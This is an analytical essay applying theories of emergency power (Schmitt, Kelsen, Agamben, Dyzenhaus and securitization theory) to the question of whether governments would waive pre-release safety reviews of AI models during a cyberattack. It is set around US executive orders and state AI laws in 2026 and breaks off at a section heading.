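# Theories of emergency powers and the executive ratchet applied to AI oversight

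## Emergency powers, AI release gates and one test case

An emergency power is authority to act outside ordinary rules on the ground that a threat is too urgent to wait for them. A government claims such a power when it imposes a curfew after an earthquake or takes over a shipyard in wartime. Sometimes a constitution or statute grants the authority in advance, and sometimes an official acts first and leaves the legal argument for later. Legal and political theorists disagree about what happens to the ordinary rules in an emergency. Some hold that the executive sets them aside, some that the law adapts temporarily and then returns to normal, and some that courts and politics constrain the executive. A separate claim, the ratchet, is that emergency authority expands in a crisis and does not fully contract when the crisis ends.

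These theories are based mostly on wars, strikes, terrorist attacks and epidemics, and artificial intelligence may provide the next case. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have set up checks on powerful models, partly because such models can help people break into computer systems. The same ability makes the models attractive to a government under attack, so a crisis could bring strong pressure to skip those checks.

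A release gate is a check that an AI model must pass before its developer deploys it. A law, an arrangement with the government or the developer's own policy may set the gate. A waiver is a decision to let a model proceed without passing the check, whether by formal order, non-enforcement or informal agreement. A fast waiver takes effect within hours or days, before any court or legislature has acted on it. Legal friction is the delay, narrowing or reversal of executive action by courts, statutes or required procedures.

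### Four ways to set a rule aside

When a hurricane leaves a city short of fuel, officials can let truck drivers exceed the legal limit on driving hours in several ways. The governor can suspend the limit for two weeks, after which it applies again. If the statute exempts relief deliveries, the governor can invoke that exemption, and nobody departs from the law. The police can stop checking logbooks. Or the legislature can repeal the limit, which frees drivers from it even after the emergency ends.

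All of these routes get the fuel delivered, but they have different consequences later. A suspension, or a waiver under a built-in clause, usually produces a dated, signed document with a stated reason, which an opponent can challenge in court. Non-enforcement may produce no document, and it leaves drivers at risk of penalties because a new police chief could start checking again. Repeal is public but hard to undo, because the rule's supporters have to win the argument for it again.

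Non-enforcement is especially hard to detect with AI models. An outsider cannot tell from a released model whether it passed its checks, and if the checks are secret, even a well-informed outsider may not know what they were.

### The gates in December 2026

Leading developers have safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what protections they want in place before release. These release gates can keep a model from the public. In spring 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, declined to release a model named Mythos because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), the company instead gave access to selected private organizations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry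 out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that takes a person about 20 hours. But a developer can lift its own gate quickly and without anyone else's approval.

President Trump created the federal gate on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Public release normally follows the partner phase, so it can come more than 30 days after the government gets access, as the law firm Fenwick's *What the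 New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes.

The review is formally voluntary. Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance, and section 5(c) gives no one a right to enforce the order against the government in court. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) described the review as voluntary in form but backed by considerable institutional machinery. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a policy organization, as objecting that a company can refuse to hand over its model but cannot refuse the label, and can neither see nor contest the benchmark. Companies that sell to the government may also be reluctant to refuse. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI said within days that it would comply.

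The working rules of the review are not public. In early August, a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Most of what is known comes from people who attended briefings. They told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves. During the review, access is limited and logged. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.

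All this makes the federal gate easy to lift. The president can amend or revoke the order, but he may not need to. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so officials could end a review after one night and still comply with the text. A developer can also withdraw. And because the framework is secret, the public might never learn that a review was shortened.

The federal government also has a looser arrangement with AI companies alongside the review. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a one-page accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says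 AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore release a model before its audit is finished without missing any of these deadlines.

State law is firmer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so a company that drops its own release gate overnight may be breaking state law. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law creates a state office to approve models. SB 53's practical effect is still unsettled, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements it will matter well beyond the state.

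The president cannot repeal a state statute. The state's legislature can, its attorney general can decline to sue under it, and in a declared emergency the governor can suspend certain statutes. The federal government's own routes are slower, and none works overnight. The Justice Department can challenge a state law in court, as it did when it joined a suit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress can displace state rules with federal ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, contains provisions on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers at frontier AI companies.

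The European Union's AI Act also binds developers of general-purpose models. As the website Compliance Hub notes, cooperating with the American review satisfies none of the Act's duties, which only EU institutions could relax. This gate may hardly matter in an emergency inside the United States, since a model that runs only in American utilities is probably not on the European market.

### A gate that disappeared without an emergency

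The June order was the second federal attempt. The first was Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order made it federal policy to test AI systems and reduce their risks before they were used. It also defined a class of "dual-use foundation models", large general models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as automated hacking or the design of biological weapons.

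Accounts differ on how strict Biden's release gate was. Ball and Frazier write that Biden required testing under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes Biden's approach as voluntary.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation was the 59th of 78 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The opening section justifies the whole list by citing diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation. It does not mention AI or declare an emergency. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed officials to review the policies that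 agencies had made under Biden's order and, where necessary, suspend or revise them, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

Biden's AI safety order had amended a 2015 order in which President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Trump therefore had to report the revocation to Congress, and in the White House letter of 17 March 2025 he added that the 2015 emergency "remains in effect". The emergency, by then almost ten years old, had outlasted a safety order that was in force for less than 15 months.

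The June 2026 order brought back a form of pre-release review about 17 months after the revocation. PPC Land calls the logic of the two orders structurally identical: the government should see powerful models before the public does. A draft that Politico published in May set a 90-day review window, but Trump put off signing it after industry and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, objected. The signed order shortened the window to 30 days.

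A president can remove a gate that rests on an executive order with a signature, even when there is no crisis. If a president removes such a gate overnight during an attack, the speed alone is poor evidence for any theory of emergency power, because ordinary presidential authority would have been enough. Gates that rest on something other than the president's own order are a harder test of these theories.

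### The test case

A developer's new model is partway through a 30-day review when a state-backed cyberattack hits the power grid. Advisers tell the president that the model could help utilities find the intruders and close the holes they came through. The president wants the model deployed that night, although the tests are unfinished.

The facts stay the same in three variants, and only the source of the gate changes.

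- (A) The gate is a federal executive arrangement, such as the review under the June order. The officials who run it answer to the president.
- (B) The gate is a duty under state statute, for instance to complete and publish a risk assessment before deployment. The developer is willing to help, but fears that the state will sue.
- (C) The gate is the developer's own policy, and the developer objects. It believes the unfinished tests matter and does not want the model running on the grid.

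Variant B assumes a somewhat stricter duty than current state laws explicitly impose. Variant C is close to a real case, since Anthropic has already held back Mythos on its own judgment.

The attack would trigger some powers at once, though perhaps not the ones the president wants. Under the Homeland Security Act, a finding that a significant cyber incident is imminent makes additional authorities and a response fund available. Ball and Frazier discuss the fund as a way to pay for repairs, technical help and network protection, but money for utilities would not remove a state duty or a developer's refusal. For variant C, the more obvious instrument is Title I of the DPA, which lets the president direct companies to accept and prioritize contracts necessary for national defense. Ball and Frazier doubt that the DPA could support compulsory vetting of models, in part because vetting has little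 direct connection to a specific, ongoing defense effort. A blackout caused by a foreign state would supply that connection, so their doubt carries less weight here. A separate question is whether the DPA covers a model that its developer considers unfit for release.

A theory of emergency power is useful here if it says four things about each variant.

One feature of a waiver is how long it takes. A waiver granted within hours or days is fast; if a judge or a legislature acts before the model runs, there has been legal friction. A second is its legal form, which could be a signed order that cites a statute, the use of a built-in clause, a quiet promise not to enforce, or a telephone call after which the reviewers declare themselves satisfied. A third is who can contest the waiver, which depends partly on its form. In variant A, it may be that nobody can, given section 5(c) of the June order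 and the secrecy of the framework. In variant B, a state attorney general with a statute to enforce could contest it, and in variant C, so could a company with a grievance and the lawyers to pursue it.

The fourth is whether the gate returns, meaning that the next model released when there is no emergency has to pass the same check. Reading the rulebook a year later is not enough to establish this, because a gate can remain in the text while officials exempt every new model from it, or it can disappear and come back in a weaker form.

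Emergency powers can also make release gates stricter. Ball and Frazier wrote their article because the administration was considering reviewing new models on security grounds, and they looked for a statute that would make such a review mandatory. Besides the DPA, they considered the Communications Act of 1934 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that gives the president economic powers after a national emergency is declared. They concluded that courts would probably not accept either as a basis for mandatory review. Yet on 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, a federal export order took two AI models offline.

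## Schmitt: the sovereign decides when the rules stop applying

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), a German constitutional lawyer, would not have been surprised by a government that disclaims a licensing power and ten days later does something close to licensing. He held that written limits on government work only while conditions are normal, and that some person always has to judge whether they are. His view, decisionism, is that legal order rests on a decision about the exception that no rule can settle in advance. On this view, whoever is in charge during a crisis will lift a release gate quickly and look for legal grounds later, if at all.

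Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933, defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial, and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. The legal philosopher Lars Vinx describes much of this record in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* (2025) and adds that Schmitt lost his influence in 1936 after infighting with academic rivals and never repented. Scholars still argue over whether ambition or his earlier ideas led him to the party. His emergency theory predates his membership by a decade, and later writers have used it for their own purposes, including Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule in their account of the American presidency.

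### From abnormal conditions to a sovereign

*Political Theology* (1922) opens, in Schwab's translation, with "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt reaches that definition in four steps.

1. Rules presuppose a normal situation. A duty to file a safety report assumes an office that can receive it and a court that can punish a late one. In Schmitt's words, "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos."
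2. Nobody can list emergencies in advance. A constitution can speak of extreme peril, but it cannot spell out the facts that will count or the measures that will help. The most it can do is name who may act.
3. Someone therefore has to decide whether an extreme emergency exists and what to do about it. The ordinary rules cannot supply the answer, because the question is whether they still apply.
4. Whoever makes that decision with final effect is sovereign, even if the constitution never uses the word.

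Schmitt's reason for keeping the decision with one person came from Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist. Bodin argued that a prince who had to consult a senate before suspending a law would also have to let his subjects dispense with him. Prince and people would then take turns ruling, which Bodin thought absurd.

Schmitt also meant something narrower by "exception" than most people mean by "emergency". He wrote that not every police measure or emergency decree qualifies, because an exception involves authority that is unlimited in principle and the suspension of the entire existing order. Skipping one safety check while courts still function and contracts still bind falls far short of that. Decisionism can apply to a release gate only in a scaled-down form, in which the sovereign is whoever can conclusively decide that this one rule does not apply in a particular case.

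The scaled-down form has weaker support. In the test case, the testing rule still applies despite the attack on the grid, since the testers could carry on for the rest of the 30 days. Waiting would be harmful, and that may be an excellent reason to waive the rule, but it is a different reason from Schmitt's.

### Restoring an order or replacing it

A year earlier, in *Dictatorship* (1921), Schmitt had distinguished two kinds of emergency rule. A commissarial dictator is given a task by an existing authority, suspends the constitution in order to protect it, and gives up the power when the task is done. The Roman dictator was the original example, and Schmitt credits Abraham Lincoln with the modern argument for temporarily suspending a constitution to save it. A sovereign dictator aims to remove the existing order, and claims to act for the people in the name of a constitution that does not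 exist yet.

Schmitt's example of sovereign dictatorship is the French National Convention, which drafted a constitution that voters accepted in 1793. That October the Convention suspended the constitution until peace returned, and it never came into force. No clause had authorized the suspension, so the Convention appealed directly to the people's power to make constitutions.

A commissarial waiver would let one AI model skip the review to deal with one attack, and the next model would face the full review. A president acting as a sovereign dictator would use the attack to replace the review with another system. At the time, an observer might be unable to tell the two apart.

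Schmitt seems to have changed his preference between the two books. The political theorist John McCormick, cited in Loevy's *An Introduction to the Theory of Crisis Containment*, argues that Schmitt went from favoring commissarial dictatorship to embracing the sovereign kind. This matters for whether a gate returns, because a commissarial dictator's job ends, whereas the sovereign of *Political Theology* also decides when normal conditions are back.

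### Article 48

Germany tested these ideas under the Weimar constitution of 1919. Article 48 let the president take the measures necessary to restore public security and order, using troops if necessary, and suspend seven listed constitutional rights. He had to inform the Reichstag, the parliament, immediately and lift the measures if it asked. A further law was supposed to set the details and limits, but the Reichstag never passed one. In a short article also called *Dictatorship*, Schmitt (1926) pointed out that until it did, the president could take whatever measures the circumstances required. Hugo Preuss, who had led the drafting of the constitution, disputed Schmitt's views on the clause. Endo (2024) examines this dispute in *Artikel 48 der Weimarer Verfassung*.

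The first president, Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 heavily. In the autumn of 1923, a military commander acting under it banned Saxony's parliament from meeting, and a government commissioner dismissed Saxon ministers. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* counts 63 uses in 1923–24, most famously against economic collapse, and notes that Ebert gave the powers back after a short period each time. The Reichstag also passed two Enabling Acts in late 1923, and the historian Matthew Stibbe finds that the centrist parties saw temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms as a way of protecting democracy. This use of temporary powers roughly matched Schmitt's description of commissarial dictatorship.

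From 1930 the Reichstag could no longer form a stable majority. When it voted by 236 to 221 that July to cancel a decree by President Paul von Hindenburg, he dissolved it and called elections. The number of laws the Reichstag passed fell from 98 in 1930 to five in 1932, while the number of decrees Hindenburg issued under Article 48 rose from five to 60.

On 20 July 1932 the chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an Article 48 decree to depose the government of Prussia, Germany's largest state. His stated reason was street violence, which his own government had helped to cause by lifting a ban on the Nazi paramilitaries. Prussia went to court, and Schmitt appeared for the federal side. On 25 October the court ruled that Papen could not permanently remove the Prussian ministers, but it left him in control of the Prussian administration for the time being (Vinx, *The Guardian of the Constitution*,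 2015). Three months later Hitler was chancellor and Hermann Göring took over as commissioner for Prussia. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, an Article 48 decree suspended civil liberties. In March an Enabling Act gave Hitler's government the power to legislate, though Hitler never formally repealed the constitution.

The history supports Schmitt's view to the extent that a parliament's right to cancel emergency measures offers little protection when the president can dissolve the parliament. But under Ebert, who had governed under the same constitutional text, the emergency powers were returned. The outcomes differed because of who held the office and whether the Reichstag could act, and Schmitt's general argument about rules and chaos explains neither factor. Schmitt was also involved in the dispute himself, arguing in court for the widest reading of the president's powers.

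### When the exception becomes routine

Giorgio Agamben, an Italian philosopher, extended Schmitt's argument in *State of Exception* (2005). He held that governments, including democratic ones, now routinely suspend ordinary law as a way of governing. Emergency measures have the force of law without being statutes, and officials stop treating them as temporary. *Legalizing Lawlessness* (2006), a review of the book, quotes him as calling the exception "neither internal nor external to the juridical order".

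The statute behind American export controls, for example, lapsed in 2001. According to Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception*, successive presidents then kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year, until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. For 17 years exporters applied for ordinary licenses under emergency authority. Agamben's thesis describes those years well, but it does less to explain why Congress finally legislated.

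Agamben's argument also makes Ebert's record less reassuring. Ebert gave the powers back every time, but a government that invokes them 63 times in two years has made them an ordinary part of governing. Agamben's claim therefore differs from the ratchet, because emergency authority can become routine without expanding.

On this view, a release gate would stay in the text while officials exempted one model after another.

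### What the critics leave standing

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist and Schmitt's main opponent, accepted that someone has to decide but denied that this puts the decider above the law. In his theory, every legal act is authorized by a higher rule that leaves some discretion to the person acting. In *Guarding the Guardians* (The New Rambler, 2016), Frederick Schauer reviews the debate using Kelsen's image of law as a frame without a picture, in which the law sets the boundaries and the official fills in the rest. A judge sentencing a burglar decides something the statute left open, but this does not make the judge sovereign. By the same logic, a rule can authorize a president to judge whether an emergency exists, and a constitutional court can check whether he stayed within the rule's limits.

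This is a good answer to the step from "someone must decide" to "that person is sovereign", but it is weaker on enforcement. Kelsen thought the court in the Prussian case should have annulled the whole decree, and he blamed its failure to do so on deference to the president, who was responsible for carrying out its judgments. Kelsen thereby comes close to conceding Schmitt's practical point. Schauer also suspects him of assuming too easily that officials would obey a court. In *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar*, Dyzenhaus (1997) prefers their contemporary Hermann Heller, who tied the rule of law to democracy, to both Schmitt and Kelsen.

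William Scheuerman, in *Carl Schmitt's Critique of Liberal Constitutionalism* (1996), objects that Schmitt caricatured the history of liberal legal thought. John Locke, for example, did not think rules could cover everything. Loevy explains that Locke gave the executive a "prerogative" to act for the public good without legal authority, and sometimes against the law. Scheuerman also charges Schmitt with repeating Kelsen's worst methodological mistakes. He may mean that Kelsen and Schmitt both separated rule and decision too sharply, so that wherever no rule applied, Schmitt saw only will unconstrained by law.

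Schmitt was right that nobody can list emergencies in advance, but this proves less than he wanted. A legislature that cannot foresee the next crisis can still set a time limit, require a vote for renewal and put some measures off limits. Schmitt accepted that such controls would make the question of sovereignty less significant, but denied that they would remove it. A cyberattack on the grid is also foreseeable, and Congress has already legislated for significant cyber incidents.

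The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus disputes the premise that law stops working when conditions are abnormal. He argues in *The Constitution of Law* that law offers moral resources even under great stress, provided that judges, legislators and the executive all take part. His evidence includes Britain's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial and formally suspended some of its human rights commitments to do so. Schmitt's sovereign would not need to give the detainees any way to challenge this, but Dyzenhaus notes that Britain let them go to a specialist tribunal to contest the finding that they were a risk.

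Dyzenhaus calls this pressure to show a legal basis *The compulsion of legality* (2009). He argues that it can lead officials to build real controls, but can also produce a "grey hole", a procedure that looks like legal protection but provides little of it. He thinks this may be worse than having no protection. In the British case, the highest court ruled against the detentions in December 2004, three years after they began. Legality therefore had some effect, but a test case whose outcome depends on one night needs something faster.

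It is also unclear whether any single person decides. Hindenburg signed the Prussian decree and Papen carried it out, but the deposed ministers also chose not to resist by force, and the court ruled partly for each side. Vinx writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a sovereign's decision will have no effect unless a large and powerful enough constituency supports him. He also points out that in many Western democracies nobody could suspend the whole legal order, and it would be odd to conclude that those countries have no law. A Schmittian can reply that these people matter only until they disagree, and that the sovereign is whoever then prevails. That may be right, but it means nobody can identify the sovereign until the disagreement is over.

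### The three variants

A forecast requires naming the sovereign beforehand. The obvious candidate is the president, who commands the armed forces and the federal agencies.

In variant A, decisionism predicts that the president will issue a waiver the same night, in whatever form is quickest. That prediction is probably right, but because the president would be relaxing his own rule, Kelsen would predict the same thing without appealing to sovereignty.

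Variant B, in which the developer is willing but a state statute stands in the way, is more revealing. Decisionism predicts that the president tells the company to go ahead, the company complies, and the state's attorney general can only sue afterwards. The Prussian case followed this pattern. The ruling came 97 days after the takeover and left Papen in charge. American states are better placed than Prussia was in one respect, because a governor may be able to suspend the duty lawfully. If the president asks the governor for a suspension and waits for a signature, the president is not behaving like Schmitt's sovereign.

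In variant C, the developer refuses. If Schmitt's decisionism is right, the president will order the developer to hand the model over, probably citing the Defense Production Act, without waiting to learn whether the statute covers a model its maker considers unfit for release. Schmitt would consider the citation irrelevant to the decision, while Dyzenhaus would think it matters because a judge can test an official's claim to statutory authority. The difference would have practical consequences if the lawyers could find no plausible statute, since Schmitt would expect the president to issue the order anyway.

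Decisionism explains how a gate opens, but it explains little about whether the gate returns. The gate should return if the president acts as a commissarial dictator and may not if he acts as a sovereign one. On Agamben's view, it survives on paper. Decisionism by itself does not predict which of these to expect.

### Who decides when a company holds the model?

Schmitt assumed that whoever decides on the exception can also carry out the decision. That may not hold for AI, because the developer of a closed model keeps the weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) on computers it controls. Its staff also know how to run the model and what the unfinished tests were meant to find.

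The president has the legal authority and the means of force, but in a cyberattack he depends on others for nearly everything he needs to know. Intelligence agencies tell him who is behind the attack, and the NSA decides which models fall under the June review. An agency head who describes a model as indispensable or dangerous may have settled the matter before the president hears of it. The president can overrule the agency, so he still makes the final decision, though perhaps only by choosing among options that someone else has written.

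The chief executive of the company is a stranger candidate for sovereign. Schmitt repeats Rousseau's remark that a robber's pistol is also a form of power, to show that power alone proves nothing in law. By that standard, possessing the weights does not make a chief executive sovereign. But on Vinx's reading of *Political Theology*, a sovereign does not need legal recognition, only the actual ability to make the decision and enforce it.

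Even by the factual standard, a developer probably isn't sovereign at present. Anthropic's refusal to release Mythos kept one tool off the market but suspended no law. In variant C, a company that refuses has a veto over one means of responding to the attack. It cannot order utilities to disconnect, call out the National Guard or release anyone else from a legal duty, and the police can enter its offices. Schmitt's definition would start to fit if the government had no other effective defense and could not run the model without the company's engineers, because the chief executive's opinion on whether the situation was grave enough would then determine what the country did. Releasing the weights publicly would remove the veto, since anyone with the hardware could run the model.

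The company's position also makes it harder to forecast how quickly the government could act. Federal agents could seize a server in a night, but they could not force the cooperation needed to deploy an unfamiliar model safely across dozens of damaged utility networks. In variant C, the president might therefore issue a waiver quickly and still have no working model by morning, because of technical obstacles rather than any restraint by the courts.

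### What would count against the theory

Decisionism can easily be made to fit any outcome. If the president prevails, he was sovereign; if a court stops him, the court was sovereign; and if he backs down, the emergency was not a true exception. Harmonious Discourse comes close to this reasoning when it interprets the June 2026 export order. The essay treats the sovereign as asleep in the earlier order, which disclaimed licensing, and awake in the export order, so opposite acts confirm the same theory.

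Testing Schmitt's theory requires fixing its terms before the event: the president is the sovereign, the attack on the grid is an exception, and the prediction is that the model will be deployed that night whatever the law says. Two outcomes would then count heavily against the theory. In variant B, the developer might keep the model offline until the state promised not to sue, and the president might accept the wait. In variant C, a judge might block the order to hand over the model, and the president might obey while the power was still out. Obedience after power was restored would be much weaker evidence against the theory, because Schmitt never denied that law governs normal times.

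## Securitization: how an issue comes to be accepted as an emergency

Vinx points out that a sovereign's decision has no effect unless enough people support it. Schmitt said little about how a leader wins that support, and securitization theory tries to explain it. Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies extraordinary measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School.

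These three treat calling something a matter of security as an act, like placing a bet, making a promise or naming a ship. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the comparison and explains that such words change a situation as well as describe it.

### From a claim to an emergency

Suppose a health minister wants to close a city's port because of a new fever. The minister is the securitizing actor, the person who presents the issue as a threat. The referent object is whatever the speaker wants to protect, traditionally the state but here the city's population. The minister claims that the fever threatens the city's survival and that there is no time for the usual hearings. This claim is a securitizing move, and it becomes a successful securitization if the relevant audience, perhaps the city council and the port's owners, accepts it. The minister can then justify an extraordinary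 measure, such as closing the port by decree.

Buzan and his co-authors held that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", a line quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field. By their account, a minister who presents a fever as an emergency does not have to close a port for the issue to be securitized. The claim only has to resonate widely enough that the minister could defend closing it. Acceptance does not prove that the fever is deadly. It shows only that the portrayal persuaded people, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*.

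Some waivers don't need securitization, as Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order showed. Persuading others that there is an emergency matters more when someone outside the executive can refuse the waiver.

### Who has to accept the claim

For Schmitt, the sovereign's decision is enough to establish that an exception exists. On the Copenhagen account, a president who declares an emergency that nobody believes in has failed to securitize the issue. The two views are closer than this difference suggests. *'Securitization' revisited* lists Schmitt among the theory's influences and quotes Wæver's remark that something "is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". Stritzel (2007) argues that the theory has two nearly independent centers, one in which the speaker's words create the security problem and another in which speaker, audience and circumstances produce it together.

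Thierry Balzacq, one of the theory's main revisers, distinguishes an internalist view, in which the word "security" itself changes the situation, from the externalist view he favors, in which the situation affects whether the word works and who can use it convincingly. A warning about the power grid is more convincing during a blackout, or when it comes from an intelligence chief rather than a software salesman. The Copenhagen School replies that security has the same underlying logic in every setting, but Wæver has conceded that an argument that is powerful in one period can sound absurd in another.

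There may also be more than one audience. Paul Roe distinguishes moral support from formal support, such as a vote in the legislature. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public of the case for invading Iraq, but Parliament approved the invasion. *‘Securitization’ revisited* therefore recommends looking for the "enabling audience", the people whose agreement gives someone the power to act.

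Acceptance is difficult to measure. One proposal is to treat a policy change as the sign of acceptance, but then the theory cannot use acceptance to explain the change. Researchers have also mostly studied successful cases, so it is hard to know how often securitizing moves fail.

### Emergencies without a speech

Didier Bigo and others in the Paris School focus less on speeches and more on the everyday work of police officers, border guards and intelligence staff, whom Bigo calls insecurity professionals. These officials build databases, share files and sort people into categories, and that work can turn an issue into a security matter without anyone announcing an emergency. Bigo found that migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking came to be grouped together as security issues this way. Tugba Basaran adds that ordinary legislation often creates seemingly exceptional arrangements,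 such as airport waiting zones where states hold arriving travelers.

The federal review of AI models fits this account well because its benchmark is secret and its rules are unpublished. A researcher who looked only for dramatic speeches might miss a waiver in that review.

Secrecy may also make threat claims easier to believe. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a conceptual paper on artificial general intelligence, argues that people with no direct experience of the technology offer little resistance to claims about abstract threats, and that states create this condition by moving development into classified programs. It argues that professionals who work with the systems every day are harder to convince. The paper does not test these claims, but they suggest that a developer's engineers could be more skeptical than Congress.

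### Threats, risks and the dispute over harm

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separates threats from risks. A threat, such as an army at the border, directly causes harm and calls for defense, while a risk, such as a town's location on a flood plain, makes harm possible and calls for lasting precautions. Corry argues that turning an issue into a risk is a different kind of act from securitizing it, with its own advantages and dangers.

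A release gate is mostly a precaution against risk, since the developer tests every model whether or not anyone expects trouble. An attack on the grid is a threat, so officials in the test case have to weigh a present danger against a precaution whose benefits nobody can see yet.

The logics of emergency and risk management can mix. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, a study of climate politics, found that apocalyptic language rarely led to exceptional measures and more often accompanied piecemeal, technocratic policies typical of risk management. Talk of AI catastrophe could likewise lead to reporting forms and technical standards.

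Scholars also disagree about whether securitization is always harmful. According to E-International Relations, the Copenhagen School sees it as a failure to handle an issue through normal politics, and Wæver warned that states may use it to expand their power. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* (2013) examines whether people can "speak climate security" without supporting the military.

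Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give an example in which securitization might help. A government that sees AI-assisted biological weapons as a national threat could require safeguards in models and stricter screening of DNA orders, which would make other countries safer too. Even so, they generally prefer ordinary regulation. They note that drug makers and aircraft manufacturers already report test results without an emergency, although registering and controlling every AI system above some level of ability would probably need securitization first. Another reason to prefer ordinary regulation for release gates is that a more immediate alarm may be enough to lift a gate that was justified by alarm.

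### Two rival claims about AI

One claim is that AI itself is the threat. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as a threat-based "macrosecuritization", one whose referent object (the thing to be protected) is all of humanity.

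In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more measured version of the claim. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which they signed, warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that work. In Corry's terms, this is closer to risk than to threat, because the signatories wanted the option to slow the work and did not call for an immediate halt.

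The other claim is that the threat is losing to a rival state. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz was describing AI as a race with China in 2016. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain", in an article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office.

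| | AI itself is the threat | Losing to a rival is the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speakers | Researchers and AI company staff | Security officials and legislators |
| Referent object | Humanity | The nation, or the "free world" |
| Danger | Systems that people cannot control | A rival with more powerful AI |
| Effect on release gates | Supports stricter checks and more time | Supports waivers where checks cost time |

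The rival-state claim can also support stricter security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that fear of China might lead the government to require companies to protect their model weights from theft, which would also keep the weights from terrorists. The same official could therefore demand both stronger server security and a shorter safety review.

In his June 2026 order, Trump refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" but also cited new national security considerations from advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also acknowledged the race, writing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but they saw that pressure as a reason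 to coordinate.

Polls do not show that the public has accepted either claim as an emergency. Roll Call cites a spring 2025 RAND survey in which 37 percent of respondents called US leadership in AI "critical", and a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 80 percent were concerned about AI. But 70 percent in the Quinnipiac poll expected fewer jobs, and people who worry about work do not necessarily believe that AI threatens human survival, let alone support emergency measures against that threat.

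The claim that a rival state threatens the nation probably has an advantage over the claim that AI threatens humanity. Buzan and Wæver argued in 2009 that states and civilizations last better than humanity does as referent objects (the things said to be under threat), perhaps because a visible foreign enemy, which humanity lacks, strengthens a group's sense of itself.

### What studies of official language have found

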